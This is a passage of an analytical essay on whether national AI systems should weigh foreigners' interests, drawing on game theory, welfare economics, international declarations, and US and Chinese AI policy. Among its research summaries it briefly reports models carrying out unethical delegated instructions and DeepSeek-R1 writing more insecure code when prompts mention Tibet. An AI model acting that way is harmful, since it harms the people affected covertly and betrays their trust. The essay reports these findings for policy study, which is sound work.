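Two small changes to the technology shift that threshold of 1/6, or about 17 per cent. It rises to 21 per cent if people recognise the other side's AI only 80 per cent of the time, because a constraint that nobody notices brings no cooperation in return. It falls to about 16 per cent if the moral AI lets its user choose freely one time in ten. A small loophole therefore makes the AI easier to adopt, which is a problem for anyone who wants a strict norm.

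The result about who adopts the norm is easier to apply to two rival governments than results that assume a large population in which losers disappear. In this model, a visible commitment leads a rival that held back out of fear to cooperate, but it gives a selfish rival no reason to do so.

### Experiments with AI delegates

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews several experiments on delegation, mostly between individuals. In one, groups had to reach a shared target or risk a loss. They succeeded significantly more often when members delegated their decisions to artificial agents, whether they chose a ready-made agent or programmed one. In simulations that also allowed people to decide for themselves, choosing a ready-made agent did best in the long run. Presumably a ready-made agent helps partly because it fixes behaviour in advance, as a treaty might.

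According to the same review, delegation can also make people more selfish, and even lead them to cheat. Ao and Wu describe experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025) in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a broad goal or training examples than when they had to specify each action. Machines also carried out fully unethical instructions far more often than human delegates did. A minister who told an AI to "maximise national advantage" might therefore get conduct they would hesitate to order step by step.

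By default, language models often behave less selfishly than game theory predicts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls them "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma, although the models differ widely and GPT-4, released in 2023, never cooperated again after one defection. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared small open-source models with people in a repeated game. People cooperated much more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the models either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed.

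It makes sense for people to be cautious with a partner they will never meet again, because that partner cannot repay them. A delegate without this caution is easy to exploit. If more advanced models also lacked it, a state could end up with a somewhat universalist AI by accident, and a government that noticed would have a reason to train the tendency out.

Even if a state adopted the norm alone, competition might remove it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents decided what seeds to plant, whom to trade with and how much output to share with humans, and rewrote their own principles after each round. Populations that started out altruistic drifted towards selfishness. Principles that restricted trade with selfish partners delayed the drift. Recursive restrictions, which presumably also covered trade with agents who kept trading with selfish ones, lasted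 longest, but cooperation collapsed more steeply once enough selfish agents had got in.

We can learn little about states directly from any of this. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which studied AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiations among several parties, notes that few experiments have yet tested situations where one person's use of AI changes other people's payoffs.

### When a leader might go first

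A state that leads the race has a better reason to adopt the norm first than one whose finished AI must deal with a partisan rival's AI. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the follower's enmity. With a lead of 0.2, cutting that enmity from 1 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.5, which lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent.

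Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, but mention unequal enmities as a possible refinement. If enmities can differ, a leader could lower the risk it faces by promising that its AI would look after the follower's people, even if the follower promised nothing.

The earlier choice between options X and Y gives an idea of the price. Winning with a partisan AI is worth 3 to the leader's people, and winning with a universalist one is worth 2. If a disaster costs them 5, the leader can expect:

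| What the leader does | Safety level | Expected result for its people |
|---|---|---|
| Builds partisan AI openly | 0.2 | −3.4 |
| Commits, and the follower mostly believes it | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Commits, and the follower does not believe it | 0.2 | −3.6 |
| Pretends to commit, and the follower mostly believes it | 0.5 | −1.0 |

The leader clearly gains if the follower believes its commitment, and loses only 0.2 if nobody does. It benefits as long as the commitment cuts the follower's enmity below 0.875, so it doesn't need much trust. A leader whose lead was already above 0.875 would have no reason to commit, since it could be almost completely safe without giving anything up.

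The leader would also face two disadvantages that the table leaves out. It could no longer use the prospect of a partisan victory to extract concessions, and it would have no reciprocal promise to protect it if the follower overtook it. Half of these races end in disaster even with the commitment.

But the leader does even better by pretending to commit than by committing. It would announce a commitment whether or not it meant to keep it, so the announcement alone should not reassure anyone. The follower's enmity ranges from 1/8 with complete trust to 1 with none. To bring it down to 0.4, the leader must persuade the follower that the chance of betrayal is no more than about 31 per cent.

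Fershtman and Judd could assume that managers knew each other's contracts because owners seldom changed them and repeated dealings would reveal their terms. But an AI's owner may be able to retrain it quickly, and in a race that happens only once, the follower has no earlier dealings to learn from. The leader would need evidence that a state only pretending to adopt the norm could not produce, and that depends on whether outsiders can check an AI's loyalties.

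### "We will if you will"

A state can also avoid going first by making its commitment depend on its rival's. Suppose instead that A publicly binds itself to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever B does. A then gets 3 if B reciprocates and 0 if B exploits it, compared with 1 if A had stayed partisan, so A has reason to commit only if it thinks the chance that B will reciprocate is more than one-third. But B gets 5 by exploiting A and only 3 by reciprocating, so it will reciprocate only if it values fair dealing at more than 2 points.

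If A instead binds itself to cooperate only if B does, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Self-interest is then enough to make B cooperate, and A risks nothing as long as it can tell what B is doing.

If state A promises to adopt the norm once state B has, B must go first and hope that A follows. If both states make this promise, both can wait forever without breaking it. To avoid this, they could agree to adopt the norm on the same day or build the condition into the AIs themselves.

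Computer scientists have studied the second approach. Ao and Wu cite work by Tennenholtz from 2004, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A program might cooperate with an exact copy of itself and defect against any other program. If both players submit this program, they will cooperate even if they play only once, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. But cooperation would fail if the two programs differed even trivially, so Cooper and colleagues (2025) developed versions in which programs simulate each other instead of comparing text.

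A conditional AI of this kind gets 3 against another like it and 1 against a partisan AI, so a state loses nothing by adopting it even if its rival stays partisan. That changes if the AI always recognises another conditional AI but mistakes a partisan AI for one with probability m. A partisan state facing a conditional AI then gets 1 + 4m on average, which is more than the 3 it would get by adopting a conditional AI itself if m is above 1/2. The conditional AI gets 1 − m on average against a partisan one. A government should therefore adopt a conditional AI if the chance that its rival has done so is above m/(2 − 3m), which is about 6 per cent when m is 10 per cent and 27 per cent when m is 30 per cent. When m is 50 per cent, the government would have to be certain that its rival had adopted one.

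Loyalty within limits, the mildest form of the norm, can work in a similar way. Suppose it counts as serious harm to leave the other side with less than the 1 it would get if both AIs were partisan. A loyal AI may then exploit a rival that tries to exploit it, because the rival still gets 1, but it may not exploit a cooperative rival, which would get 0. Two such AIs can therefore sustain cooperation, and a lone adopter is not exploited if it predicts its rival's behaviour correctly. In this example, the mildest norm is the easiest for a state to adopt first. *Norms for Beneficial A.I* (2019) describes a related design, an AI that seeks the highest payoff for itself while the people it meets do no worse on average than they would have done against another human.

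Ao and Wu find that people can also protect themselves if they are able to refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI. In one resulting equilibrium, everyone, including the selfish, uses the moral AI and gets a payoff of 3. In others, the selfish still do better. States can refuse to trade or share data, but they can't refuse to be the target of a cyberattack, so refusal would protect them in only some of their dealings.

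Conditional AI is also not fully universalist. It stops weighing the interests of the rival's citizens when their government builds a partisan system, even though most of them had no say in that decision.

### Pressure at home

A government that adopted the norm alone would have to defend its choice to people who don't share its view of the rivalry. They would easily see the losses whenever the national AI passed up a gain at home for the sake of foreigners, but the benefit, a less dangerous race, would be almost invisible to them. An opposition party could promise to restore an AI that puts the country first, and a rival state that expected that party to win would discount the commitment from the start.

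Armed forces have to plan for a rival that does not reciprocate. They may see an AI that gives weight to the interests of an enemy's people as a weapon that could fail when they need it most. They would probably ask for an exemption, and a government that had adopted the norm alone would find it hard to refuse. But an exemption for military systems would leave out the AI that the rival fears most, so the commitment would do little to slow any race between the two states.

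Companies would be divided over the norm. Ao and Wu cite Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that less constrained AI may win in the market, because it can behave well when that is useful and still take other profitable actions. They also note that OpenAI sets some rules that neither customers nor users can override, whereas xAI puts more emphasis on user control within legal and safety limits. A developer bound by a national norm might fear losing domestic customers to a less constrained foreign competitor. But a developer that sells abroad has a reason to want the norm, since a foreign hospital or bank would hesitate to buy an AI that favoured the seller's country. Such exporters may be the most promising source of domestic support for adopting the norm first, although their reason applies more to commercial products than to military ones.

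Opposition at home could make a lone commitment more believable, because a government planning to cheat might not want to anger its voters and generals. But the same opposition makes a government less likely to adopt the norm, and its successor less likely to keep it. A conditional offer is much easier to defend, because the government can tell voters that their AI will make no concessions until the other side's AI makes them too.

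## Whose interests count, and how much

An AI that weighs everyone's interests needs a rule for weighing them. The weight on outsiders, w, sets how much all foreigners count as a group relative to a state's own people, so it does not determine how the AI should divide its concern among foreigners. Rivals could accept a universalist norm in principle and still disagree sharply about the weighting rule, because different rules favour different countries.

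### Four rules, four policies

Suppose state A has 1,400 million people, B has 340 million and C has 10 million, roughly the sizes of China, the United States and a small European country. B owns an AI that must choose one of four policies. The table shows what each policy brings the average person in each state:

| Policy | A (1,400m) | B (340m) | C (10m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 3 | 0 | −4 |
| K | 1 | 1 | 6 |
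| L | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| M | −1 | 3 | −1 |

If every person counts equally, the AI multiplies each state's average by its population and adds the results. If every state counts equally, it adds up the three averages. States might instead set the weights by bargaining power, with 40 per cent for A, 50 per cent for B and 10 per cent for C, which makes a component the other two need. If the commitment only bans serious harm, B's AI does whatever is best for B's people unless another state's people would lose more than 2 each.

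| Rule | J | K | L | M | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per person (millions) | 4,160 | 1,800 | 2,730 | −390 | J |
| Equal weight per state | −1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | K |
| Weight by bargaining power | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | L |
| Ban on serious harm | banned | 1 | banned | 3 | M |

J is also the best policy for A's people, L for B's and K for C's, so each state can propose a rule that sounds fair and selects the policy that is best for its own people. If every person counts equally, A's people get 80 per cent of the weight, but if every state counts equally, a person in C counts 140 times as much as a person in A. The effect of the ban depends on who owns the AI, since an AI owned by A would choose K under the same ban.

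K is the only policy that benefits all three populations, but B's AI would never choose it by simply giving every foreigner the same weight, w. It would choose L if w were below about 0.49 and J if w were higher. C's people are too few to affect the total.

### What an impartial planner would do

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi asked how an impartial planner should rank policies with uncertain results. Greaves sets out Harsanyi's conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The planner and each individual must follow expected utility theory, which ranks a policy by the average utility of its possible outcomes. The planner must also respect the Pareto principle, which says that one policy is better overall than another if it is better for someone and at least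 as good for everyone else. Harsanyi proved that, under these conditions, the planner ranks policies by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

This rules out some policies. If the figures are utilities and the AI can choose at random, no set of positive weights makes M the best choice in the example. Choosing K one time in three and L the rest would give A's people 1, B's 3 and C's 0 on average, which is as good as M for B's people and better for the other two groups. An AI that picks M because of the ban therefore violates Harsanyi's conditions, although the random choice would sometimes produce L, which the ban is meant to prevent.

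But J, K and L each come out best under some set of weights, and the theorem does not determine which of them is best overall. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), who defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism, also arrive at a weighted sum. To get equal weights, a planner needs a further axiom, anonymity, under which it makes no difference who receives which benefit.

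A promise of equal weights means little without a common scale for utility. Utility has no natural unit, so doubling all of one party's figures and halving its weight leaves the planner's ranking unchanged. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* explains that this is why nobody can separate the weights in Harsanyi's theorem from the utilities. Two governments could sign a treaty that gave their peoples equal weight and still disagree about how to scale each people's utility.

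In another of Harsanyi's arguments, an observer chooses policies without knowing which member of society they will be. But he took for granted who the members were. An observer with an equal chance of being any of the 1,750 million people would choose J, which is worth about 2.4 on average. One with an equal chance of belonging to each of the three states would choose K, which is worth about 2.7.

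States might also object to adding up utilities at all. Mononen recounts the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 objection. Suppose one policy gives you a utility of 1 and me 0, and another does the reverse. A planner who weighs us equally is indifferent between choosing either policy outright and tossing a coin to decide, although the coin toss seems fairer. Rivals deciding which of them will host a joint laboratory might well insist on a coin toss.

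### One AI with two owners

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider parties that also disagree about the facts. They imagine two nations deciding whether to own one very powerful AI jointly or build two rival ones. If the nations cannot agree on what the joint AI should do, they may end up racing to build their own, so Critch and Russell look for terms that would make joint ownership attractive to both.

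In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. An even split gives each 20. But suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement.

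A robot with fixed weights could not carry it out. Whatever the cake's colour, such a robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, gives Alice the whole cake if her share is above 2/3, and divides it between them otherwise. An AI is efficient if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, with each owner judging by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient AI must multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner assigned to what the AI has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.45 and 0.05. Alice then has 90 per cent of the total weight, so she gets the whole cake.

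The same rule can shift an AI's priorities over many years. Suppose states A and B share an AI that hands out a benefit each year, and each state values the whole benefit at 30 and half of it at 20. A thinks the chance of a serious AI accident in any year is 50 per cent, and B thinks it is 10 per cent.

| After | What happened that year | A's share of the weight | Who gets the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
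| Start | – | 50% | shared |
| Year 1 | no accident | 36% | shared |
| Year 2 | no accident | 24% | B |
| Year 3 | accident | 61% | shared |

A quiet year counts only mildly against A, which had given it an even chance, whereas an accident counts heavily against B.

Giving more weight to the government whose predictions prove right makes joint ownership more appealing before signing, because each government expects to be right. Once events have shown which one was, the other may get nothing. Critch and Russell note that the scheme works only if the owners still honour the contract at that point.

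Desai, Critch and Russell showed this in a small simulation in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). An AI agent moved across a grid on behalf of two owners with different goals. The first owner believed that the agent's moves always worked, and the second believed that they failed one time in five. In a world where moves always worked, the agent initially headed for the second owner's goal, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards the first owner's. The second owner's expected reward then fell sharply. In another run, where moves could fail, the first failed move reduced the first owner's weight to zero, because that owner had thought failure impossible. A government that was too sure of its forecasts could lose all influence over a shared AI in the same way.

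Alice and Bob also expect more from the bet than it can deliver. They expect 27 each, or 54 in total, but giving one of them the whole cake brings only 30 between them, while an even split would bring 40. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning, and think this "spurious unanimity" gives society no compelling reason to prefer a duel. A memorial article, *Philippe Mongin*, applies the idea to two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues more generally that agreement carries less authority when people agree for different reasons.

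This weakens the case for letting a shared AI settle bets between governments, especially since their citizens would bear the losses. The governments could compare their evidence first, which might remove some of the disagreement. Critch and Russell assume that the owners already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is a lot to expect of rivals with secret intelligence. In a longer version of the argument, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) warns that owners may also misreport their beliefs. Using two separate AIs with fixed weights would mean giving up gains that both governments expect, but neither population would lose its protection over its government's bad forecast.

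### Bargaining over the rule

States cannot choose a norm on efficiency alone. As Critch points out, an AI that serves only one of its owners is also efficient, since any change that helped the other owner would hurt the first.

Suppose A and B negotiate without C, and the AI will face the choice among the four policies many times. A and B will reject K, because L gives A's people the same and B's people more, and they will reject M, because L is better for both. They will therefore want some mixture of J and L. If the AI picks J a fraction p of the time and L otherwise, A's people get 1 + 2p on average and B's get 4 − 4p. If both populations would get 0.5 without an agreement, both gain at any p below 0.875. But A wants p to be as high as possible, and B wants it to be zero.

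Economists call such a set of outcomes, where neither side can gain unless the other loses, the Pareto frontier. In a prisoner's dilemma, the difficulty is reaching the frontier. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that disputes over global communications were about which point on the frontier to choose, and that relative power explained the results. States formed no regime for radio broadcasting or observing the Earth by satellite, where power was unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. They did agree on rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could get what it wanted alone, and they changed those rules as power shifted.

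If each side's partisan AI can do the other serious damage, both need to agree on a universalist norm, much as two radio stations on the same frequency need an agreement. But a state with a large enough lead may be able to act without anyone's consent, like a state whose satellites can photograph its neighbours.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed solving such bargaining problems by choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Unlike equal weighting, this doesn't require a common scale, because changing one side's units leaves the choice unchanged. In the example, p comes to about 0.31, which gives A's people 1.6 and B's 2.75. If B could get 2 without an agreement instead of 0.5, p would fall to 0.125, leaving A's people with 1.25 and B's with 3.5.

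B would therefore benefit from a stronger fallback even if B never used it. Setting the weights by bargaining power thus rewards a state for building powerful partisan AI before it signs, which is a serious drawback. Critch notes that a party also has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement. Equal weight per person would remove these incentives, but the AI would always choose J, which gives B's people nothing, so B would do better to walk away.

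### Does "humanity" hide one power's values?

Some critics would expect the strongest state to call its own preferred rule impartial. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the historian E. H. Carr argued that dominant powers tend to mistake their own interests for those of the world. Nineteenth-century Britain, for instance, recommended free trade to everyone when Britain had the most to gain. Carr thought most people who made such claims were sincere, which made the claims harder to see through.

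The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, argued in *The Concept of the Political* (1932) that a state fighting in the name of humanity takes a word that belongs to everyone and uses it against its enemy. He thought this made the enemy appear to be outside humanity and could make the war more brutal. A government could similarly describe an attack on a rival's data centres as a defence of humanity against partisan AI.

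The four policies give this suspicion some support. An AI that counts every person equally picks J, as would a partisan AI built by A, so B could not tell from that choice whether the AI was impartial or loyal to A. B would need to see cases in which the two designs choose differently, and A would presumably prefer a rule that made such cases rare.

Yet Carr still saw a place for common principles among states. He thought that politics needed both morality and power, and that an international order would last only if the strong made some sacrifices for it. This suggests testing a proposed norm by asking whether the state proposing it would ever lose by following it.

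Defenders of a norm can also ask for less. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the philosopher Michael Walzer describes watching people march through Prague in 1989 with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once what they wanted, although they might have disagreed with him about how to run a health service. He concludes that people with very different moral traditions can share a "thin" morality, which mostly forbids brutality and oppression. Washington and Beijing could likewise agree that their AIs must not disable hospitals, even if the two governments disagree about what makes a good life.

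This answers Schmitt better than it answers Carr. A mutual ban on attacking hospitals treats neither side as outside humanity, but somebody still has to decide what else counts as serious harm. One government may include economic sanctions and another censorship. A norm that covers less causes fewer such disputes but leaves more to partisan choice. In the example, the ban lets B's AI choose M, which makes both A's and C's people worse off.

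### Peoples or persons

Political philosophers disagree about whether the parties to a fair international agreement are persons or whole peoples. John Rawls favoured peoples in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined representatives who choose principles without knowing how large or powerful their people are. They would agree to keep treaties, not to intervene in one another's affairs, to respect basic human rights and to help societies too burdened to govern themselves decently.

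Rawls thought that peoples would reject a rule that maximised total welfare, because none would agree in advance that another people's gains could outweigh hardships imposed on it. C's representatives object to J for the same reason. Rawls also thought that the duty to help a people ends once it is free and able to govern itself. He describes two such countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. In his view, the richer country owes the other nothing.

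Cosmopolitans think that individual people are what ultimately matter. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz argued that Rawls's reasoning about justice within a country should apply to the whole world, because nobody chooses where to be born and countries already depend on one another through trade. On this view, global inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the world's worst-off people. A cosmopolitan could also respond to Rawls's example by saying that children born in the poorer country never chose the leisurely life.

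An AI built on Rawls's principles would be loyal within limits and help bring the poorest societies up to a minimum. A cosmopolitan AI would keep transferring benefits well beyond that point. Neither would necessarily count every person's gains equally, since Beitz's principle gives priority to those who have least.

Rawls's version is easier for governments to sign because it leaves them in charge of their own people's interests and asks for smaller sacrifices. But his principles apply fully only among peoples that are liberal or at least "decent", meaning they are peaceful, respect basic rights and consult their members. A norm that required Washington and Beijing to certify each other as decent would probably never take effect. The collective-action case requires only that each side expect the other to keep the agreement.

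### Those without a seat

A bargain between A and B can harm people outside it. Whatever mixture of J and L they choose, C's people lose between 3 and 4 each.

A ban on serious harm to anyone, including people outside the agreement, would rule out J and L. A's people would get 0.5 without an agreement, so A would accept one only if the AI chose K at least three-quarters of the time and M otherwise. C's people would then gain at least 4.25 on average. A and B have no selfish reason to add this ban, though, because both do better without it under Nash's solution. C might persuade them by threatening to withhold its component, but a country with nothing the others need would have to rely on their goodwill or on allies.

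Future people cannot bargain. They also fall outside Harsanyi's theorem as Greaves presents it, because the theorem assumes a fixed population and a choice about AI may affect who is born. If each future person counts as much as each person alive now, their numbers can decide the outcome. Suppose J made each of 100 billion future people worse off by 0.05. Their total loss of 5,000 million would exceed the 4,160 million that people alive now gain from J. Governments could appoint a trustee to speak for future people, but the trustee's estimates would be highly uncertain, and each government would have a reason to appoint someone who expected future people to need what that government already wanted.

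Some future people already have advocates in each state, because citizens care about their own descendants. Foreigners' descendants have fewer advocates there, so a state that protects the future for its own citizens' descendants may do little for them. A shared danger, such as a lasting loss of control over AI, is an exception, because protecting one country's descendants from it would protect everyone's.

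Animals have even less to offer in exchange. An AI could consider them only as far as people care about them, or it could count their suffering directly. Counting it directly could change the AI's choices considerably, since people farm tens of billions of animals a year. States sometimes protect animals by treaty, as with the trade in endangered species, but they do so because their own citizens want it. A norm justified entirely by what rival states can do for each other gives an AI no reason to count animals directly.

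## What states have declared and what they ask of their AI

Since 2023 governments have promised several times that AI will benefit humanity as a whole. If those promises covered whom an AI favours, rival states would already have the outline of a universalist norm. The main texts are these:

| Text | Operative words | Who accepted it | Legal force | Demands on an AI's loyalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
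| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | AI should be safe and human-centric "for the good of all" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; no country attending refused | None | None |
| UN resolution led by the US, March 2024 | No use of AI "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" | The General Assembly, without a vote; over 120 co-sponsors, including China | Recommendation | Respect for human rights, outside the military domain |
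| UN resolution led by China, July 2024 | A "non-discriminatory business environment" and help for poorer countries | The General Assembly, without a vote and with US support | Recommendation | None |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI "for People and the Planet" | About 60 countries and organisations, including China; the US and UK refused | None | General ethics only |
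| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | AI can be "an international public good that benefits humanity" | China alone, as an invitation to others | Policy statement | None |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | "Sarvajan Hitaya, Sarvajan Sukhaya", roughly welfare and happiness for all | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | None | None |

All six documents describe AI as something that should benefit people everywhere, but none sets a weight on outsiders' interests or mentions AI that favours the country that built it. The drafters were concerned with how people develop AI and who shares in its gains. A state could build an AI that gives outsiders no weight (w = 0), help poorer countries use it, and still keep nearly all of these promises.

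The American-led resolution comes closest to a rule about loyalties, because people of every nationality have human rights. It resembles loyalty within limits, where the serious harm is violating someone's rights. An AI that picked option X, which gains 3 at home and loses 5 abroad, would break such a rule only if the loss abroad violated somebody's rights. But the General Assembly limited the resolution to non-military AI, which leaves out the systems rivals fear most. Only 35 of the 85 governments that discussed military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 endorsed a list of principles for it, and the United States and China did not.

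But China's plan also calls for respect for national sovereignty, which would let each government decide what values the AI on its territory should have. Calling AI a public good suggests that everyone should be able to use it, but a widely available AI can still favour one country.

We also can't infer much from who signed. At the Paris summit the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned against excessive regulation, and the United States did not sign the statement. Britain also refused, saying the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The New Delhi declaration a year later required nothing of the United States, so the same American administration was able to endorse it even though its delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

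### Plainer words and a binding treaty

Researchers and entrepreneurs drew up the 23 Asilomar principles in California in 2017. The last is that people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ideals and "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". It closely follows Bostrom's common good principle, but it also explicitly rules out development for the benefit of a single state or organization, which none of the six texts in the table does. Company heads such as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but they bind no national government.

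Even the Asilomar principle leaves w open. It states the purpose people should have in building a superintelligence, and an AI that benefited everyone but favoured its makers five to one might satisfy it. Unlike the governments' declarations, the principle would clearly exclude w = 0.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, but China has not. Unlike the declarations, the treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, but it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three Council members. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, equality and the ban on discrimination.

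The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, governments can either apply the convention's obligations or take other suitable measures. The only text with legal force therefore covers a government's use of AI to decide on welfare payments much more firmly than its use of AI against a rival.

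### What China requires

Governments have been much more specific about the values they require of AI at home. In 2023, seven Chinese agencies issued interim measures that require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Their systems may not generate content that endangers national security, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Under a technical standard from 2024, an assessor tests compliance by asking the model at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable.

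The same measures are unexpectedly universalist in one respect. Providers must take steps to prevent discrimination on several grounds, including nationality, and the test questions cover this kind of discrimination too. A Chinese chatbot that insulted foreigners or gave them worse service could therefore break Chinese law.

But China's ban on discrimination doesn't require a model to give weight to outsiders' interests. A model can treat foreign users politely and still advise a ministry to take option X. The same article also includes a duty to protect China's interests and image, and a regulator is unlikely to treat support for Beijing's position on Taiwan as discrimination. The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not govern what the armed forces build for themselves.

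### What the United States requires

The Trump administration published its AI action plan in July 2025, three days before China published its own. The plan set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and presented exporting American AI to allies as a way to keep them from depending on rivals. It treats other countries mainly as customers and partners. Their people may well benefit, but the plan doesn't require American AI to take that benefit into account.

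The plan also covered the values of models that the government buys, and Trump signed an executive order the same day requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The budget office turned this into contract requirements in December 2025. The order calls for "nonpartisan" tools, but this refers to neutrality in American domestic controversies, such as those over diversity programmes. A model with w = 0 could meet the requirement. Agencies may also make exceptions for national security systems.

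Both governments therefore already tell developers which values a model should have, and they enforce those demands through licensing or purchasing. A demand about an AI's loyalties would be of the same kind. So far, officials have mostly made these demands to protect a domestic political order.

The US defence department's dispute with Anthropic shows that the American government opposes company limits on how it uses AI. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and supplied its model Claude for classified work, but it refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and to write permission for any lawful use into its contracts.

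Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Dario Amodei declined, and that day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

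The two sides disagreed about who should set limits on a military AI, but neither asked for an AI that weighs everyone's interests. Anthropic's first limit protected only Americans, and Amodei said he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He justified the second limit mainly by arguing that current AI was too unreliable to be trusted with weapons and would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. Any protection this limit gave foreigners would have been a side effect.

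The department's phrase, "any lawful use", arguably gives outsiders more protection. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage, whatever the civilians' nationality. An AI that followed this rule would have to give some weight to an enemy's civilians, although the law doesn't specify that weight, w, and leaves commanders to compare the harm with the advantage. The law also covers little of the economic pressure or other harm that an AI could inflict on a rival's people in peacetime.

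### Whether models already favour some countries

Developers might give a model national loyalties without any government asking them to, because the model learns from text written by people in particular countries. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues came close to measuring w directly in *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. They then fitted a utility scale to the choices and used it to calculate how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one life in another.

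GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. That would put w, the weight on outsiders, at about 10 for Japan. If the result is right, an American developer built a model that undervalued Americans, presumably by accident.

The figure may be misleading. The model had to pick one outcome from each pair, so it could not answer that lives count equally. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that survey-style measures of a model's cultural values can change a great deal with the format of the questions. A model's questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to what it would do with control of a power grid.

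On political questions, models seem to favour their home country. In 2025, William Guey and colleagues gave 11 models 19,712 prompts about seven disputes between the United States and China. They wrote the prompts in English and Chinese and worded each claim both in favour of one side and against it. On a scale from −2 (strongly for China) to +2 (strongly for the United States), American models mostly leaned towards the American side and Chinese models towards the Chinese side. But some models' leanings reversed when the language or wording changed, so a single test in one language could easily mislead a government.

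Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios written by experts and asked what they would advise states to do. All of the models treated countries differently, often recommending more escalation and intervention to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. Alibaba's Qwen2 and models from Meta and Google were among the most hawkish overall. It is hard to say which country this bias favours, because bolder advice might help the United States get its way or draw it into a war it would regret.

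Refusals differ more clearly by country. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from both countries 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's 32 per cent, while the American models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 per cent. A US government centre that tests AI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The centre is part of one of the rival governments, and the American action plan had required officials to look for this bias in Chinese models but included no equivalent check on American ones.

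In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 per cent of cases when prompts contained no politically sensitive terms, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the increase could be an accidental effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

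That result is the most relevant to a universalist norm, because the people affected would suffer a practical harm and might never notice it. It also shows that rules about what a model may say can change how well it serves different groups. A state that wanted an even-handed AI would have to test how well it works for people in different countries, as well as what it says about them. But most of these studies used models from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

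### The American and Chinese versions of one agreement

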